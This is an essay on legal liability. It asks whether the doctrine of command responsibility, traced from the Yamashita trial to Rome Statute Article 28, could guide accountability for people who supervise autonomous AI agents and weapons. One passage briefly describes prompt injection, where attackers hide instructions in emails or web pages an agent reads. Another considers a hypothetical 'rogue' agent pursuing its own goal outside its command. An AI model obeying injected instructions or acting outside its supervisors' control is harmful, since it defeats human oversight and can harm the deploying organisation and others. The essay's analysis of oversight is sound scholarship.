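# Command responsibility as a model for supervisors of autonomous AI agents

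## What command responsibility is, and what supervising an AI agent involves

Command responsibility is a rule of international criminal law under which a court can convict a superior over crimes that subordinates committed, if the superior knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The superior need not have ordered the crimes, helped with them or wanted them to happen. The superior's wrong is failing to act against a crime despite having the power and good reason to do so. Lawyers also call the rule superior responsibility, because it covers civilians as well as officers. Its modern history starts with the trials after the Second World War, especially that of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out the rule in the most detail.

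Over the past decade a number of lawyers have tried to extend this rule, or the thinking behind it, to machines, starting with weapons. It now seems natural to try the same with AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems without a person approving each step. Organisations assign people to direct these agents, monitor them or answer for what they do. Such a supervisor gives instructions, cannot watch everything and can call the agent off, so the role seems a good deal like a commander's. How similar the two roles are depends on what the rule requires and what the supervisor does.

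### The three elements

The usual list of requirements comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up in 1993. The tribunal's judges drew it up in *The Prosecutor v. Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic* (1998), better known as the Čelebići case after the Bosnian prison camp where the crimes took place. No international court had needed to formulate and apply the principle since the 1940s. The prosecution has to prove three things:

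1. The accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime. Rank on paper does not settle this. The test is effective control, the material ability to prevent the crime or punish it.
2. The superior knew of the crime, either beforehand or once it had happened, or at least "had reason to know" of it. "Had reason to know" is a form of constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a person who lacked the real thing. The ICTY judges found it only where the superior possessed information that pointed to a risk and called for further inquiry.
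3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the perpetrator. Only measures within the superior's actual power count.

The verdicts illustrate how the list works. Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, took a direct part in some of the mistreatment, but the judges held him responsible for the killings only as a superior. They sentenced him to seven years. Hazim Delić got 20 years for murders and torture he took part in himself, but the judges acquitted him of every charge based on superior authority because the prosecution had not proved that he held any. Zejnil Delalić, whom prosecutors had charged over his alleged command of the camp, was acquitted on all counts.

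All three elements presuppose that a subordinate committed a crime. It is less clear whether the superior's failure must also have caused that crime. The Čelebići judges said no, because a failure to punish cannot cause a crime that has already happened. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists causation as a fourth condition because the Rome Statute has words to that effect.

### How Article 28 is laid out

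The ICTY's statute had one rule for all superiors, while the Rome Statute has one for military superiors and another for all others.

| | Article 28(a) | Article 28(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is liable | A military commander, or someone effectively acting as one | Any other superior |
| For whose crimes | Forces under the commander's effective control | Subordinates under the superior's effective control |
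| State of mind | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes |
| Link to the superior's own field | No separate requirement | The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
| Failure | Did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities | The same |

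Both halves also require that the crimes occurred "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly, which is the causal wording the *Practical Guide* refers to.

The state-of-mind row matters most for AI. A commander can be guilty under (a) for not having known, while a civilian can be guilty under (b) only if they knew or had a clear warning, and carried on regardless. Someone who oversees agents at a bank or a software company would fall under (b), if under either. In both cases, the ICC can try only natural persons, so it could not try a company or an AI agent. It is also limited to the gravest international crimes, such as genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, so it could not try a supervisor because an agent wired money to the wrong account.

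### What the doctrine is not

Command responsibility is easy to confuse with other forms of liability for what someone else did. The example of a prison camp shows how they differ.

A commandant who tells a guard to beat a prisoner is guilty of ordering the crime under Article 25 of the Rome Statute. A supply officer who hands the guard a length of cable for the beating is guilty of aiding it, which at the ICC requires that she acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Command responsibility addresses a failure to act, as when the commandant gives no order and supplies nothing, but hears from a medic that prisoners keep turning up with broken ribs after the night shift and makes no inquiry.

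In the case of Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez (2001), an ICTY trial chamber ruled that superior responsibility requires the knowledge and the failure to act as well as a position of authority. The chamber said it is "not a form of strict liability". Strict liability is liability without any fault, so a dairy that sells contaminated milk may commit an offence however carefully it ran its plant. A strict rule would convict a camp commandant of every beating in the camp simply because he was in charge.

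Command responsibility also differs from an employer's vicarious liability. When a courier hits a cyclist while making deliveries, his firm usually has to pay for the injury, even if it chose and trained him with care. Command responsibility instead leads to a criminal conviction, and it requires the superior to have been personally at fault. On the prevailing view, the superior is convicted of the subordinate's crime rather than a lesser offence of neglect. Critics have long complained that this is more than a mere omission deserves.

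### What an agent supervisor does

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the running example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and enters the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop to ask whether it should look up the expense policy, and then carry on. The employee chooses the goal and answers one question, and the agent handles the steps in between.

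When an organisation uses agents on a larger scale, supervising them becomes a job with distinct parts, many of which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Someone decides what the agent is for, and whether it must follow a fixed procedure or may use its own judgment. Someone grants it permissions and credentials, which determine which databases it can read or change and whether it can reach the open internet. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied where necessary to a particular person or department, so that there is a record of who answers for it. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

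Once the agent is running, the supervisor approves some actions and lets others proceed without approval. IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice the median length. The supervisor also monitors the agent by reading logs or, more often, relying on alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access, and needs a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

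How much of this a person does in real time varies widely. At one extreme the human approves every step; at the other the agent works alone and somebody may audit it afterwards. Practice has been moving towards the second. CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff, cites Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with every action approved in advance in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were still supervising, but by stepping in when something looked wrong rather than by checking each action. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and it worries about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance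 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 with new practices on automation bias, multi-agent systems and agents bought from third parties.

Many people besides the supervisor also shape what the agent does. Anthropic breaks an agent into four layers: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. The developer trains the model. Another firm may sell the platform on which the agent runs, and others may provide the tools. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, typically controls some of the harness, the choice of tools and the environment. In IMDA's illustration of how a deployer might divide the work, senior managers set the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor, security staff define the guardrails, and ordinary users report faults. Outsiders can also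 influence the agent through prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will process.

Agents can also direct other agents. Claude Code hands parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that this raises new questions about how users can follow and steer the work. The designated supervisor may therefore have only a few of the means of controlling the agents, and the commander's role, if anyone has it, may be divided among several people and more than one company.

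### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes a serious wrong and no human meets the conditions for blame. The standard example is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Suppose an officer launches one against tanks and it kills a column of refugees. Most crimes require both prohibited conduct (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), which at the ICC is normally intent and knowledge. The machine has no mind, the programmers did not intend the refugees' deaths, and the officer neither wanted the refugees dead nor was aware that they would die in the ordinary course of events.

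People with this worry turn to command responsibility because it can apply to a person who neither performed the act nor intended it, provided that this person was in control, had some kind of warning and failed to respond. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided", and Article 28 is one such exception. Prosecutors already use command responsibility in much this way against leaders whose direct involvement they cannot prove. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, remarks that it has become a "panacea" for anxieties about the gap. She also points to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks the problem is overstated.

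The proposals differ in how much they would change existing law. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that a human's control over such a weapon replicates the relationship between commander and soldier, so the existing doctrine could already apply. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes adapting the principles of command responsibility and accessory liability to war crimes generated by AI. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining "meaningful human control" over weapons. All three works are about war. Applying their arguments to a purchasing agent or a coding agent is an extra step, because an office has no military discipline and the harm will seldom be an international crime.

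Whether command responsibility legally applies to a person who oversees AI agents and whether it is a good model for new civilian rules are separate questions that can have different answers. The first depends on statutes and how courts have interpreted them, and under Article 22 of the Rome Statute judges may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy. On the second, a legislature could borrow the doctrine's tests of control, knowledge and reasonable measures and attach them to a fine, a licence or a claim for damages, without convicting anyone of a war crime. Spadaro answers the two questions differently for weapons. She holds that the doctrine does not cover a weapon's "crimes", because a weapon cannot be a subordinate, but that it remains a useful guide to what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use such weapons.

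## From the Yamashita trial to Article 28 of the Rome Statute

Tomoyuki Yamashita took over the Japanese army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before the Americans landed on the island of Leyte. They reached Luzon, the main island, in January 1945, and he held out in its mountains until he surrendered on 3 September. During those eleven months, Japanese forces murdered civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. Yamashita had ordered Manila evacuated, but a naval garrison then fought for the city. The battle and the accompanying massacres killed more than 100,000 civilians. In Batangas province, south of the capital, American prosecutors counted more than 25,000 victims of what they called a deliberate plan of extermination. They also listed the starvation of prisoners and the poisoning of a well that was many people's only source of drinking water.

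Three weeks after Yamashita surrendered, the US Army served him with a charge that he had "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his men, "permitting them to commit" atrocities. Nobody accused him of committing the atrocities himself. A military commission of five American officers, none of them a lawyer, tried him in Manila and heard 286 witnesses between 29 October and 7 December 1945. The prosecution filed 123 particulars, 59 of them on the opening day.

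### What he knew and what he controlled

Yamashita's lawyers hardly disputed the killings, so the main issue at trial was his connection to them. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), a report by the UN War Crimes Commission, the Allied body that collected such cases, summarises the evidence. In his opening statement, the prosecutor argued that the crimes were so notorious that Yamashita must have known about them if he was making any effort to do his job. If Yamashita did not know, the prosecutor said, "it was simply because he took affirmative action not to know".

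There was little direct evidence that Yamashita knew of the crimes, and some of it was unreliable. A Filipino collaborator claimed to have heard Yamashita refuse, through an interpreter, to revoke an order to kill all Filipinos. The alleged interpreter testified that he had interpreted no such conversation. Colonel Hideo Nishiharu, who headed Yamashita's legal section, was a better witness. He said he told Yamashita in December 1944 that there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas, and suggested leaving their punishment to tribunal officers and the military police. According to Nishiharu, Yamashita nodded. About 600 people were then killed without a trial. Yamashita denied that Nishiharu had told him this. An interpreter for the military police described how one Manila garrison tortured suspects, and said Yamashita had commended the garrison in writing for suppressing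 guerrilla activity.

Yamashita's defence was mostly that he lacked control over the troops. Only 120,000 of the roughly 300,000 Japanese troops on Luzon were under his command when he arrived, and the rest were added piecemeal. The naval troops in Manila passed to him in early January 1945 for tactical purposes only, so he could order them to advance or retreat but could not discipline them or replace their officers. By the time of the massacres he was 150 miles away. American attacks and Filipino guerrillas had cut his communications, and he testified, "I found myself completely out of touch with the situation".

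The prosecutor replied that reports of guerrilla activity in Batangas had still reached Yamashita. According to the UN War Crimes Commission's account, he argued that Yamashita had issued a broad order to suppress the guerrillas and then made no effort to see how his troops were carrying it out. If Yamashita could not control them, he should have told his superiors so that they could relieve him. The prosecutor also cited the rule in ordinary law that anyone in control of a "dangerous instrumentality" must take due care to protect others from it. That analogy arguably suits an AI agent better than an army, since it does not require a subordinate who can commit a crime.

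The commission convicted him on 7 December and sentenced him to hang. It accepted that he had faced difficulties, including the speed of the American advance and the poor discipline of his men. But it found that the atrocities "were not sporadic in nature", that Japanese officers had often supervised them methodically, and that Yamashita had failed to provide the effective control that the circumstances required. It reasoned that a commander could be criminally liable where such crimes were widespread and there was "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control the criminal acts". Five of his lawyers asked for clemency, arguing that his failure amounted at worst to "unintentional ordinary negligence". The reviewing generals, including Douglas MacArthur, rejected the request.

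### What the Supreme Court decided

Yamashita's lawyers then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled against him 6–2 in *In re Yamashita* on 4 February 1946, with one justice taking no part. The petition was for habeas corpus, a procedure for testing whether a detention is lawful, so the majority asked only whether the commission had the power to try him. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the Court was not concerned with guilt or innocence.

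On the charge itself, Stone concluded that the law of war requires a commander to take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to stop his troops from committing atrocities, and that a commander who does not may be personally answerable. He reasoned that the law of war exists to protect civilians and prisoners, and that it would largely fail if the commander of an invading army could neglect their protection with impunity. He also relied on treaties, including the 1907 Hague Convention, which requires a lawful force to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates".

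The majority left it to the commission, whose officers had heard the evidence, to decide what Yamashita had done to prevent the crimes and whether it was enough. "We do not weigh the evidence," Stone wrote in a footnote. The decision is therefore authority for a commander's duty to control troops, within the limits of the commander's power, but it offers little guidance on how to judge a breach. It does not settle whether a commander must have known of the crimes to be held responsible.

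The majority also held that neither the American Articles of War nor the fair-trial rules of the 1929 Geneva Convention protected an enemy soldier on trial for war crimes, so the commission could admit hearsay and untested affidavits. A week later, in *Application of Homma* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this ruling to reject another Japanese general's challenge, and the same two justices dissented. The Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February.

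### The dissents

Wiley Rutledge's dissent was mainly about the trial. The defence had three weeks to prepare for the first 64 items and, in effect, three days for the other 59, and the commission refused every request for more time. He also noted that it was unclear what Yamashita had been convicted of, because the charge and findings were consistent with either a deliberate failure to restrain troops he knew to be committing crimes or a negligent failure to find out. Rutledge took the case to be about deliberate failure, since the parties had presented it that way. He said the conviction therefore lacked admissible proof, because the only evidence of knowledge was affidavits and depositions that the defence could not test by cross-examination. He relied on defence counsel for this description of the evidence and could not fully check it. It seems overstated, given that the UN report describes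 Nishiharu as a witness.

Frank Murphy attacked the charge because the prosecution had not alleged that Yamashita took part in the crimes, ordered them, condoned them or even knew of them. Murphy could find no precedent for convicting a commander without such an allegation. He noted that authorities disagreed about what the Hague phrase about a responsible commander meant, and he denied that it made the commander of an army under destructive attack criminally liable for his troops' crimes. He also pointed out that the US Army's manual had allowed punishment of commanders "under whose authority" troops committed war crimes until the Army deleted those words in November 1944.

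In his best-remembered passage, Murphy restates the charge as a speech by the victors. In it, the Americans say they did everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and succeeded. They now condemn him for inefficiency in controlling those troops, and judge him by "the disorganization which we ourselves created in large part". Murphy accepted that commanders could be punished for clear failures to prevent atrocities. If there had been some element of knowledge, he wrote, "the problem would be entirely different". He warned that if knowledge was not required, no one in command "from sergeant to general" was safe, and perhaps no future president either.

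This seems right about Manila in February 1945, where Yamashita had little power over the naval troops and few ways to learn what they were doing. It is much less convincing about the military police in the autumn of 1944. The Americans had not yet landed on Luzon, Yamashita had his headquarters in Manila until 26 December, and he admitted that the military police were under his command. His own chief of staff testified that, after complaints about their methods, Yamashita got their commander removed. The testimony was meant to help him, but it also suggests that he had heard enough to act and had some power to do so.

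Murphy's objection also applies outside war. If a company triples the number of AI agents that one employee supervises, takes away her access to their logs, and then disciplines her for missing a fraudulent payment, it is punishing her for a lack of control that it created. A civilian rule modelled on command responsibility would need an answer to this objection, and the majority's phrase about measures "within his power" only partly provides one.

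### Strict liability or inferred knowledge?

Many lawyers have read the case as one of strict liability, in which the commission hanged Yamashita for being in charge. The charge did not allege that he knew of the crimes, and the commission did not expressly find that he did. His lawyers said at the time that the only possible basis for holding him responsible was his status as commanding general. Twelve newspaper correspondents who attended every session held a secret ballot on whether they would have voted to hang him, and all twelve said no.

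On the opposing reading, the commission concluded that Yamashita did know, because crimes on this scale and under officers' supervision could not have escaped his notice. The word "permitting" in the charge supports this reading, since it is hard to permit something without knowing about it, as the defence itself said. The findings also contain a statement that the crimes were so extensive that they "must either have been wilfully permitted" or secretly ordered by Yamashita.

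But that sentence only reports what the prosecution set out to show, and the commission did not repeat it in its conclusions. The UN report calls the evidence about what he knew conflicting.

The commission's words fit negligence, the view that Yamashita should have found out about the crimes and did not try hard enough, better than they fit inferred knowledge or strict liability. A duty to "discover" crimes makes sense only for a commander who does not yet know of them, which counts against inferred knowledge. Under strict liability, the commission would have had no reason to consider his difficulties or to ask what the circumstances required. The prosecutor also called it a clear case of criminal negligence. Still, in its conclusions the commission named no report that Yamashita had ignored and no step that he could have taken, and a negligence test applied that loosely is hard to tell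 from strict liability. *World War II Trials* attributes the lasting controversy partly to "an ill-worded opinion" by a lay court and partly to a book about the case.

Something close to the strict version survives as a professional custom in the US Navy, which holds captains responsible for their crews' decisions. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) describes this tradition and distinguishes it from the international doctrine. In 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship while its captain was off the bridge for the night, and seven sailors died. The officer on watch had broken the rules by not calling him. The Navy relieved the captain and brought court-martial charges, which it later dropped for reasons unrelated to their substance. Pyle argues that the captain should be held no less responsible if an automated system had been steering. Her argument rests on military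 tradition and the special powers of command, so it does not easily apply to an office manager.

### The post-war judgments

Other courts soon used the Manila formula. In 1947 Australian military courts at Rabaul convicted two Japanese generals on nearly the same wording, sentencing Hitoshi Imamura to ten years in prison and Masao Baba to death. According to *Jus Gladii* (de Laine, 1979), later war crimes courts found the principle highly persuasive. Many of them still looked for evidence that the commander had known of the crimes. A Chinese tribunal that sentenced General Takashi Sakai to death in 1946 said it was inconceivable that he had been unaware of two years of atrocities by his troops. French law covered superiors who had "organised or tolerated" crimes, and Dutch law covered those who deliberately permitted them. In 1948 the UN War Crimes Commission thought the principles "not yet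 settled". It was unclear how much a commander had to know, whether he had to look for crimes, and how much he had to do before any had occurred.

By 1947, American judges at Nuremberg were examining command responsibility more carefully. In the case of Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was charged over medical experiments at Dachau, they asked in turn whether he had known that the experiments might be inhuman, whether he had the power to stop them, and whether he had failed to act. They acquitted him on that count because the prosecution had not proved that he knew.

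The Hostages judgment of February 1948 concerned German generals whose troops had killed hostages and civilians in the Balkans. Field Marshal Wilhelm List claimed he had not known about some of the killings. The judges replied that staff send reports to a commander's headquarters for his benefit, so he cannot ordinarily plead that he did not read them. They added that if a report is plainly incomplete, he has to ask for more. The judges thus specified what the duty to "discover" required, and theirs is the post-war ruling most obviously relevant to a supervisor who leaves an agent's logs unread.

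In the High Command case that October, a different panel, judging generals from the Eastern Front, moved further from Yamashita. It held that being in the chain of command was not enough to make a commander guilty. "There must be a personal dereliction," the judges said, and if it consisted of poor supervision, it had to be a "wanton, immoral disregard" amounting to acquiescence. A senior commander has to delegate, and may generally assume that his subordinates will carry out their tasks lawfully. On a point Murphy had also raised, the judges observed that nobody could charge the President of the United States with his forces' crimes merely because he was their commander-in-chief. Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb was not convicted for the murders that SS killing squads committed in his area, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of them and acquiesced.

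The international tribunal at Tokyo extended command responsibility to a civilian. Kōki Hirota was Japan's foreign minister when its army took Nanjing in December 1937 and began killing and raping the inhabitants. Diplomats' reports reached him almost at once. He raised them with the War Ministry, which assured him that the atrocities would stop, but the reports kept coming for at least another month. The judges held that he should have insisted on immediate action in the cabinet, and that relying on assurances he knew to be worthless was criminal negligence. They also convicted him of conspiracy and of waging aggressive war, and he was hanged in December 1948.

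Hirota clearly knew about the crimes, but his power to stop them was doubtful because, as foreign minister, he did not command the army and could only have pressed his colleagues to act. The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, dissented and would have acquitted him. A conviction on these facts would be difficult under the effective-control test that the ICTY later adopted.

### From Medina to Rome

The next prominent American case was the 1971 court-martial of Ernest Medina, a US Army captain who commanded the company that murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai on 16 March 1968. The military judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, told the panel that a commander was responsible only if he actually knew that his men were committing or about to commit a war crime and wrongfully failed to act. The panel could not infer that knowledge from his position alone. The panel acquitted Medina.

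Yamashita probably could not have been convicted under that instruction without much better evidence. The US Army's 1956 field manual was stricter than Howard's instruction, since it also covered a commander who "should have knowledge" through reports or other means. One explanation for the difference is that the prosecution had charged Medina with manslaughter under American military law, not with a war crime. Critics thought the Army held its own officers to a lower standard than its enemies. The case changed no international rule, but it showed how much the outcome could depend on one phrase about knowledge.

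States agreed on a treaty text in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who failed to take all feasible measures within their power, if they knew of the breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. The Red Cross draft had said "should have known", and the United States, six years after Medina, had proposed "should reasonably have known". The final wording requires that the superior had some information. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to make sure their troops know the rules, to prevent and report breaches, and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. The protocol did not settle whether a superior's failure was a crime or a disciplinary matter, and left the penalty to each state.

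The statutes of the ad hoc tribunals, adopted in 1993 and 1994, allowed an international court to apply the rule directly. The three elements in the Čelebići list come from the wording of these statutes, which includes the phrase "had reason to know". The statutes also extended the rule to genocide and crimes against humanity, and the Rwanda statute applied it to crimes committed in a civil war, whereas Article 86 deals with breaches in international conflicts. The UN Secretary-General's report proposing the Yugoslav statute described this liability as "imputed responsibility or criminal negligence", which did not settle the old question about its nature.

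The delegates who met in Rome in June 1998 to found the ICC worked from a draft with many passages in square brackets, which marked wording not yet agreed. The brackets in the article on command responsibility left open whether it should extend beyond military commanders, and whether it should make superiors criminally responsible or merely not relieve them of responsibility. One option would have said that a commander should have known "owing to the widespread commission of the offences", which is more or less the case against Yamashita. The delegates chose the broader "owing to the circumstances at the time" for military commanders. The United States proposed the separate paragraph for civilians.

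Article 28 departs from the earlier statutes in other ways too. It expressly states that the superior "shall be criminally responsible", and it lets a superior who cannot punish the offenders meet the duty by referring the matter to authorities who can. Its causal wording was also new. The ICC convicted the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba under the article in 2016, but its appeal judges acquitted him two years later.

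## Whether an AI agent can be a subordinate that commits a crime

Article 28 makes a superior responsible for crimes "committed by" forces or subordinates. A court would have to find that an AI agent was a subordinate and that its act was a crime before asking what its supervisor knew or did. Spadaro thinks a machine fails both conditions, while Buchan and Tsagourias think it can meet both. They are arguing about weapons, but most of the dispute also applies to civilian agents because it is almost entirely about what a machine is, rather than its purpose.

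### A tool with no guilty mind

Spadaro starts from the wording of the treaties. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I concerns commanders' duties towards members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control". Commentators take "forces" in the Rome Statute to mean organised armed forces, groups and units. Guénaël Mettraux's treatise on the doctrine describes the relationship between superior and subordinate as one between two individuals.

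She explains the treaties' wording by the criminal rule's origin in an older military principle, responsible command. Under that principle, authority passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private, and a human being at every level takes on legal duties with it. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense, a basic morality and enough flexibility to apply a general rule to a new situation, and where training fails, the threat of punishment may still work. A weapon cannot take on legal duties or be threatened with punishment. She quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who denies that soldiers and weapon systems sit on a sliding scale, because soldiers are subjects of the law and weapons are objects. On that view, a weapon does not become a soldier however autonomous it is.

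Spadaro accepts that people can control autonomous weapons. A commander can confine one to an area or withdraw it from the field, as he can with any weapon. An artillery officer decides when the guns fire and can have them withdrawn, but that does not make them his subordinates. Spadaro mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. In her view, such perceptions do not change a weapon's legal status.

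Her second objection is that a superior's responsibility derives from the subordinate's crime, so the crime has to be complete, including its mental element. The war crime of attacking civilians, for example, requires that somebody *intentionally* directed the attack at them. An autonomous weapon sent against tanks that kills a column of refugees has no intent, so on Spadaro's reading it has committed no war crime for which its commander could be responsible. The objection would apply even if a court accepted that the weapon was a subordinate. She adds that nobody can punish a machine, which is a separate problem for the superior's duty to punish.

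### The case for a machine subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias begin with a commander who releases a highly autonomous cyber weapon into a changing environment, where it picks its own targets. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The facility's network had no connection to the internet, so whoever released the worm could not communicate with it afterwards. If a weapon like that attacked a hospital during a war, its commander might have neither intended nor foreseen the attack. Buchan and Tsagourias turn to command responsibility to fill the resulting gap in responsibility.

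Buchan and Tsagourias concede that command responsibility rests on a relationship between humans. But they think a soldier is a subordinate because of his place in an organised system, through which the commander plans, gives orders, monitors the results and corrects mistakes. The system limits the soldier's independence, although he still makes decisions himself. In their view, an autonomous cyber weapon has the same kind of place. The commander steers soldiers through personal authority and the institutions of the army, and the weapon by technical means, but they do not think this difference defeats the analogy.

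They therefore conclude that a weapon is not disobedient when it does something other than what the commander wanted, because it has processed the order differently and is still carrying it out within the system. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon, which acts on its own initiative towards a goal outside the framework of command. They say the commander has then lost control, so command responsibility cannot arise. This exception is odd, because a soldier who murders prisoners against orders is also pursuing his own goal, and the doctrine exists largely because of such soldiers. The commander is liable if he could have stopped or punished the soldier. If the analogy with soldiers is sound, command responsibility should also be possible for a rogue agent whose supervisor can still revoke its credentials.

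Buchan and Tsagourias first respond to the objection that a machine cannot commit a crime by suggesting that it may have a kind of guilty mind. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness, and they think a weapon can be aware of a circumstance by sensing it, and of a consequence because its code predicts that an attack will destroy the target.

They prefer a different argument, which doesn't depend on the machine having a mind. They say that a crime, for the purposes of command responsibility, is a prohibited act. The act is wrongful because it is harmful, and mens rea matters only for attributing it to a moral agent. So if a weapon targets a civilian network, it has done a prohibited act, and its commander has to respond.

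They give three reasons for reading the law this way. A commander can be liable without knowing which of his soldiers committed the crime, and they argue that nobody can establish the culprit's state of mind if he need not be identified. A commander also has to intervene before a crime is complete, when some of its elements are still missing. And courts have applied the doctrine to inchoate crimes, which the law punishes even if the offender did not complete the intended offence.

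Buchan and Tsagourias's most interesting reason concerns defences, which some legal traditions divide into justifications and excuses. A soldier who kills a civilian in self-defence has a justification, so the law accepts what he did and his commander is not liable. A soldier who kills a civilian while severely mentally ill may have an excuse, which means that the killing is still unlawful but he is not to blame for it. Chantal Meloni, who wrote a book on command responsibility, argues that his superior can still be guilty of failing to prevent the killing or to refer it to the authorities, although not of failing to punish a man who is not to blame. Buchan and Tsagourias take this to show that a superior can be liable when the subordinate is blameless, and they treat the machine as they would the mentally ill soldier.

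### Is a machine like an excused soldier?

Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional. They cover the rare occasions when the law does not blame a soldier for his act. A soldier can normally form criminal intent, whereas a machine, by its nature, never can. She sees no convincing reason to drop the requirement of a complete crime.

Her conclusion seems right, but a better reason for it than rarity is that an excused person usually still has the mental state the crime requires, while a machine has no intent. A 15-year-old who shoots a prisoner normally means to shoot him, and so do many mentally ill soldiers. The law spares them for another reason, such as their age or their inability to understand that the act was wrong. Rarity also doesn't account for a militia whose fighters are all 15. The ICC could not try any of them, because it cannot try anyone who was under 18 at the time of the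 crime, but their leader would hardly escape conviction on that ground.

Buchan and Tsagourias blur this distinction by describing the impaired soldier as lacking mens rea. If he was so ill that he did not realise he was firing at people, his case resembles the machine's, but then it is far from clear that he committed a war crime for which a superior could answer.

Without the mental element, it is also hard to tell crimes from other events. Civilians die in accidents and in lawful attacks, and often the only difference between those deaths and a war crime is what somebody intended or knew. Similarly, if an agent pays £40,000 into the wrong account, the bank statement looks the same as it would if an employee had stolen the money, but whether it was theft depends on somebody's state of mind.

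The other arguments also have weaknesses. Judges can be sure that whoever shot 40 bound prisoners meant to do it, even if they cannot name him. Under Article 28, a commander can be convicted only for crimes that his forces "committed", although his duty may begin before a crime is complete. Buchan and Tsagourias rely mainly on the view that the doctrine punishes a commander's own neglect, so that the subordinate's guilt matters less. But they admit that the wording of Article 28 makes the commander liable for his subordinates' crimes.

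The resulting gap in liability covers only the commander who should have known that a weapon would kill civilians but did not. As Buchan and Tsagourias themselves point out, a commander who launches a weapon, aware that it will kill civilians in the ordinary course of events, is a perpetrator in his own right, so the prosecution need not prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

### "Digital subordinates"

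Scharf and Bazzy revived the idea of a machine subordinate in 2026, but applied it to a different kind of machine. They write about Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to recommend targets for humans to approve. Gospel identifies buildings, and Lavender scores individuals by how closely they resemble known militants. According to press reports they cite, Lavender initially marked as many as 37,000 men and had an error rate of up to 10%. Analysts often spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man.

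Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat such systems as "digital subordinates". Their superiors would include field commanders as well as developers, procurement officers and operators, who would each count as commanding a layer of the system. The commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design, test and update the software properly. Discipline would fall on the humans involved because, Scharf and Bazzy write, these systems are not sentient and do not make decisions autonomously.

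That concession undermines the proposal. If Lavender does not decide anything and an analyst approves each name, then a person has acted, and a court can examine the analyst's state of mind in the ordinary way. The analyst who took 20 seconds fits the role of subordinate much better than the software does. Scharf and Bazzy also want judges to make this change by adapting the existing doctrine, which is hard to reconcile with the Rome Statute's ban on extending crimes by analogy.

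In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) sides with the dominant view that AI systems cannot be held responsible for their own acts, because they have no conscious awareness and cannot suffer the consequences of punishment. He reports that some scholars expect AI systems to become independent enough to be held responsible. On superior responsibility, he largely agrees with Spadaro that an AI system is a tool and that only a legal person capable of mens rea can commit the underlying crime.

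In one of Coco's scenarios, a general under pressure to get results deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. Coco thinks it is unclear whether superior responsibility would apply as it would if human troops had attacked the school. He says lawmakers could make commanders strictly liable for every failure of an AI system, but it would be a stretch to read that into existing law.

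Coco's analysis is also a problem for Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal, which is to treat AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and the people who knowingly rely on them as accessories. Coco points out that an accessory must assist a crime, and if a fully autonomous system did everything, there was no crime unless the law first gives machines legal personality and a capacity for mens rea. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the Rome Statute's rule on contributing to a group's crime, but that rule refers to a "group of persons".

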